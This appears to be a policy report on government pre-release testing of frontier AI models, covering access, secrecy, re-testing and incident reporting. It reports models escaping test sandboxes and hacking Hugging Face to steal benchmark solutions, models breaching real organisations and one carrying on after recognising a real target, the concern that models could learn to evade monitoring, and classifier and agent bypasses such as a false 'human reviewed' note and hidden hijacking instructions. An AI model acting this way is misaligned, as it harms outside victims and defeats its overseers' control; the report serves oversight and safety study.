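UK AISI's access also depends on each developer's willingness to grant it. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, causing concern within the British government. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic. Ticong points out that the institute had been able to test the previous model, Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had restricted it to selected American organisations.

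Neither side gave a reason, so the two possible explanations here are guesses. One is the hacking-test incident that UK AISI had disclosed in August. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and Anthropic afterwards paused some outside hacking tests. The other is that Anthropic was still limiting Mythos 5.1 to American users because of what the model could do in cybersecurity and biology.

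The loss of access seems to have been short, since UK AISI's monitoring research, published in December, includes a test of Mythos 5.2 before its release. But the case showed that when testing is voluntary, a developer can withhold the model that testers most want to see. A longer standard testing window would not fix this. The public might not have known that the institute had missed a model if the newspaper's sources had not talked.

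### What outsiders can check

In June 2026 administration officials, including Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while agencies put the executive order into effect. The center could continue testing models and sharing results within the government. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes it.

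Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, argued in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios on 30 June that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), wrote to the Commerce Secretary on 13 August to demand the reasons for the halt and for the changes of leadership (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models.

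The halt was partial, since CAISI still published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models that were already public. Outsiders most need CAISI's results on unreleased American models, because they can't yet test those models themselves.

The executive order's testing framework is secret as well. A White House official said on 3 August that it was complete, and staff went over it with selected companies the next day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already seen a draft and sent joint comments, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). They reportedly asked the government not to interfere with developers' A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product.

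Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed people who described it to Axios. It applies only to closed models, which users can't download, and only to those that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, it limits which employees can use the model and requires secure storage and detailed access logs.

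Leaving out open models limits what the tests can prevent. If testers find a danger after release, the developer of a closed model can add safeguards or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall an open model that people have already downloaded. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for open models, though the order's voluntary terms would not have required anyone to submit them.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The government agreed that month to a narrower list of documents, but on 30 October it refused to release any of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's letter. The government had found 30 records totalling 60 pages, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July. It withheld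 the framework under exemptions for classified information, material protected by other laws, and internal advice.

Agencies have good reason to keep some details of their tests secret. If an agency published its hacking tasks, attackers could use them to improve their own systems, and developers could train models on them, which would make the scores meaningless. The National Security Agency's tasks may also reveal which weaknesses it knows about.

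That reason justifies keeping the tasks secret, and perhaps the exact threshold, but it is less convincing for the rules of the review, such as how a company takes part, how long the tests last and who may see the results. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Stan argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) that the secrecy favours the large companies that have read the framework over competitors that haven't. She reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the government to publish the framework.

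If a government announces only that a model has passed a classified test, outsiders cannot tell whether the testers had three days or thirty, or whether the model failed a task because of a broken tool. The announcement leaves out details they need to judge the test, such as the number of attempts and the faults the testers repaired, which the two institutes gave in their 2024 reports on Claude and o1.

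An agency could publish much of this record without helping attackers. It would reveal little about the tasks by publishing the number of testing days, the model version, the token budget, the type of scaffold and the share of transcripts that staff read. UK AISI keeps many of its hacking tasks private but reports budgets and success rates for them.

The Federation of American Scientists objects to the National Security Agency's unchecked role. For the parts that must stay classified, it recommends instead that the Defense Department appoint independent assessors from federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. The assessors could catch technical errors that the agency had missed, and the government would still make the final decision. The federation concedes that this would take more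 time and money. If the assessors had to finish their work within the same 30 days, the agency's own testers would have even less time with the model.

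## What changes after the test

A sound test result can go out of date in two ways. People may get the tested model to do more than the testers did, so its score no longer reflects what it can do. Newer models may also overtake it, so its score is still right but no longer shows what the best AI can do. A government has to retest the old model in the first case and test the new models in the second.

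### The version that people receive

The released model can already differ from the one that was tested. UK AISI's first published test of Claude Mythos Preview used an early checkpoint. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave a much stronger version to the companies in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). UK AISI did not publish its results for the stronger version until May.

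The April version finished the simulated attack The Last Ones in six attempts out of ten, compared with three for the early version. Ten attempts are too few to prove a difference, because two equally good versions could produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time. Epoch AI has stronger evidence from an index that combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks. On that index, the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval, 3 to 13 months). The early version was close to GPT-5.5, which was about three months ahead. The index includes UK AISI's own results, so it is not a fully independent check.

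Developers also change models that are already on sale. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares the company's new models with the latest versions of its older ones, and warns that the older models' scores may differ from those published at launch. Someone who looks up a test of GPT-5.5 may therefore be reading about a version that customers no longer use. OpenAI doesn't say how much these updates changed dangerous abilities, if at all.

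### Tools, techniques and prices

A developer can add tools to a model after the test, which could greatly improve its performance. In the 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, biology software raised the model's score on one set of questions from well below that of human experts to slightly above it.

Tools can also create weaknesses that the model alone doesn't have. ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, can operate a computer and use websites on a person's behalf. CAISI had early access to learn how the system worked, and then attacked the released product. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two flaws that could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but when it combined them with hidden instructions that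 hijack the agent, the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A test of the model's own hacking ability would not have revealed them, because they were faults in the product's security.

Users and outside programmers find better techniques too. In late 2024, scaffolds built by outsiders raised success rates on SWE-bench by almost 40% compared with a basic scaffold. Something similar may be true of hacking. After Anthropic presented software flaws that Mythos Preview had found, the startup AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of them. If AISLE is right, small models already had more of this skill than most people had noticed. But recognising a flaw in a piece of code is probably easier than finding it in a large program.

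Falling prices let more people use a model the way a well-funded tester would. AISI compared the cost of two models at advertised prices, using only hacking tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. The difference reflects a newer model doing the same work for less, not a price cut on the older one.

### Progress by newer models

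UK AISI estimates that time horizons on hacking tasks double every 4.7 months, which gives a rough idea of how quickly new models overtake a tested one. At that rate, the best model's horizon grows by a factor of 2^(t/4.7) after t months, or about 2.4 after six months. If a government tests the best model in January and measures a horizon of one hour, the best model in July would have a horizon of about 2.4 hours. The January model would still have a horizon of one hour with the same scaffold and token budget.

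The factor depends on which trend continues. UK AISI's earlier estimate of eight months gives a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.4. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and UK AISI could not tell whether these results were an exception or the start of faster progress.

A tested model can become more capable when it is given a larger token budget. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' estimated 80% horizon from about 2 hours to 14. If horizons keep doubling every 4.7 months, new models would need about 13 months to gain as much. The 14-hour figure is uncertain, but a government that watched only new models could miss a large change in what people do with old ones.

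Newer open-weight models, which anyone can download, also give more people access to old abilities. UK AISI found that the best ones matched the hacking results of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. It warned that this doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jump by Mythos Preview.

### Findings from continued access

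On 12 September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each described their work with CAISI and UK AISI. Both companies had let the institutes keep testing after a launch.

The institutes attacked several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, the filters that look for attempts to get harmful help from Claude. One attack got past an early version just by adding a false note that a human had reviewed the text. Another disguised a harmful conversation so well that Anthropic redesigned the system instead of patching that one weakness. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) states that the testers found weaknesses both before and after release, but doesn't specify when they found each one.

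UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some of the weaknesses came from OpenAI's product configuration and let harmful material through without triggering moderation.

These findings concern safeguards and product security. Neither company describes a dangerous ability that testers missed before release, and both chose which examples to publish. UK AISI's second test of Mythos Preview is better evidence that continued access can change estimates of a model's abilities.

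Developers also learn from their own staff's use of a model. Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing Mythos Preview's behaviour before letting staff use it more widely as an agent, but found it hard to probe long runs on a network in that time. The most concerning behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use inside the company, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

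### The breaches of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. The break-ins happened during hacking tests with some safeguards turned off, so they aren't evidence of what customers do with released products.

OpenAI (2026) reported on 21 July that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype had been working on ExploitGym, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. The models used a previously unknown flaw to get out of their isolated environment and onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the test's solutions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers, and that Meta's models had also hacked real systems during tests before release.

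Anthropic's three cases were less sophisticated. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had told the models they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake gave them a connection. Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model each got into a different organisation's systems while looking for a flag. They used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords.

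Earlier tests had covered this kind of hacking. In April, UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network. The new information was mainly about how the models behaved. Opus 4.7 identified its target as real and carried on, Mythos 5 reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation, and the research model stopped. Capability tests aren't designed to predict such behaviour, so the breaches don't show that one had failed.

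The OpenAI case is harder to judge. OpenAI's system card, published on 9 July, states that in tests GPT-5.6 Sol could find flaws and parts of attacks but could not complete an attack on a hardened target on its own. Twelve days later OpenAI described a complete attack on a real company, Hugging Face. The two statements don't necessarily conflict, because the stronger prototype took part and Hugging Face may have been easier to attack than the test targets. OpenAI also pointed to UK AISI results in which models like Sol could sustain long attacks, and concluded that the incident showed such abilities "do apply in real-world settings". Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol found and exploited serious, previously unknown flaws in several real systems. Testers had therefore examined these abilities, but simulated networks could not show how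 well they would work against a real company.

OpenAI never intended to release the prototype. A review tied to a release date would not normally include such a model, and the American executive order covers only models that a developer plans to give to trusted partners. In its disclosure, OpenAI doesn't say whether the government tested the prototype.

### What observed use can show

When people use a model for real work, it encounters software and defences that no tester designed. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% more in May, just after Mythos Preview reached the Glasswing partners. A test with planted flaws could not have measured this effect.

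But the count doesn't show how much of the increase came from the model. Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was clearly better at building attacks, but that its advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget was uncertain.

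Records of use can also reveal behaviour too rare for an ordinary test to find. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and counted the replies that broke its rules. It forecast 8.6 violations of its harassment policy per 100,000 replies. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 replies would contain no violations about 92% of the time. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 in the same way and compared the results with real use, the typical error was a factor of 1.2. This accuracy is encouraging for common kinds of rule-breaking, but it provides little evidence about what a rare, skilled attacker could do.

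Privacy limits what developers can see. OpenAI used only ChatGPT conversations from people who allow the company to use their data to improve its models, and someone planning a crime has good reason to refuse. It also left out conversations with images or other media.

Victims may not notice an attack either. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations its models had broken into, and neither had detected the activity. Anthropic had missed it too, although it had the transcripts and the earliest case dated from April. Only six of the 141,006 runs it later reviewed were involved, so someone who read 1,000 at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one.

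A lack of known attacks is weak evidence that a model is harmless. Some sceptics argued that Mythos Preview could not be very dangerous, because GPT-5.5 was about as capable and its launch had not caused a catastrophe. But that comparison rested partly on an early checkpoint, and safeguards or luck could also explain the lack of a disaster.

METR warned in its review of GPT-5.6 Sol that if a future model caused fewer incidents, it might have learned to evade the monitoring rather than to behave better. METR considers this impossible to check in a traditional pre-release test because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

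When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer can't see what they do with it, ban them or add a filter. Users can also remove the safeguards that come with the model. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of UK AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times. If testers find a danger after an open-weight model is released, they can warn defenders, but nobody can recall the copies.

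### Re-testing

A safety margin is based on guesses about how a model will change after testing, while new tests can account for the actual changes. UK AISI's 2024 list of reasons to re-test a model includes new tools, better scaffolds, services that let customers train the model further, and newly discovered ways around safeguards.

Tests triggered by events save work, but somebody has to notice the event. A developer knows when it has added a tool, but a better scaffold may spread among users without any announcement. Testing on a fixed schedule would catch such gains eventually, though it would also mean testing some models that haven't changed. If an institute gave ten models a light test every three months, and each test took a team one to two weeks including checks and reporting, it would need 40 to 80 team-weeks a year, not counting any deeper follow-up tests.

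UK AISI's second test of Mythos Preview shows that re-testing can be useful. But the institute re-tested because it had received a newer checkpoint, so this case doesn't show whether a schedule or a list of triggers would work better.

Testers also need to review their own safety decisions. UK AISI wrote in its *Incident Report* on the hacking test that went wrong in July 2026 that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It began auditing past tests for similar behaviour that staff might have missed.

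### Staged release

A developer can make up for some of the time and realism that a short test lacks by giving a model to a small group first and widening access later. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners about two months before it released a public version with extra safeguards. In that time, UK AISI tested the stronger checkpoint and the partners tried the model on their own software. Mozilla judged the model to be as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw.

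The partners were defenders with no reason to misuse the model, so their reports are better evidence of its usefulness than of what a criminal would do with it. Staging the release also delays sales and makes everyone else wait. There is no comparison with a similar model released to everyone at once, so it isn't clear how much harm the delay prevented.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol with hacking filters that block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and planned to reduce the burden on ordinary users as it learned from real-world use. Until then, much of that burden falls on legitimate security workers.

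Staged release is especially valuable for open-weight models, because a developer can offer the model on its own servers before letting anyone download it. Moonshot AI planned a gap of up to eleven days between these two steps for Kimi K3, and the British and American institutes published a partial assessment in that time. A longer gap would have allowed more tests while Moonshot could still change its plans.

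The Institute for Security and Technology wants developers to combine staged release with live monitoring and repeated authorisation, so that wider use of a model would require more than one approval. That would address changes after launch, but the institute bases its argument mainly on Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview.

### Continued government access

Long-term access gives testers time to learn a system and to test it again after the developer has fixed it. By the end of the 2025 work on biological safeguards, UK AISI needed sophisticated methods to defeat all of OpenAI's filters at once. Its attempts also set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker. UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

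OpenAI concluded that such work can "yield more value than one-off pre-deployment evaluations". The evidence supports this for safeguards, though the testers had deeper access as well as more time. OpenAI showed them the reasoning of its internal monitors and turned off the system that bans accounts. This one case doesn't show how much they would have found in two weeks with the same access.

The work takes a lot of effort on both sides. OpenAI met with UK AISI about once a week and built special versions of the system for the institute, while Anthropic kept in daily contact with its testers at critical times. A developer also has to reveal how its defences work. Under a voluntary agreement, it can end access at any time.

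### Incident reporting

Incident reports let one organisation look for a problem that another has already found, and the events of July 2026 are good evidence that this works. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin a review two days later, and by the next day Anthropic had identified all three of its own cases. Irregular had provided the test environments in those cases. On 29 July it told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also broken into a real website after a similar mistake over internet access, according to OpenAI (2026).

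Such reviews take staff time and can embarrass the company that publishes them. They may also expose the victims, which is why Anthropic released only one transcript at first. In the meantime, it had to stop all its hacking tests, which delays the measurement of new models.

How quickly organisations respond to an incident depends on their own rules. UK AISI contained its incident on 28 July, within about an hour of noticing it, but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August that one of its models was involved. OpenAI has since promised to set clearer rules for when outside testers must notify it.

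Public databases help people compare cases, but they can include only what someone has noticed and disclosed. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, dates Anthropic's breaches to between April and July. Nobody could have listed the April case at the time, because neither Anthropic nor the organisations it later reached knew anything had happened.
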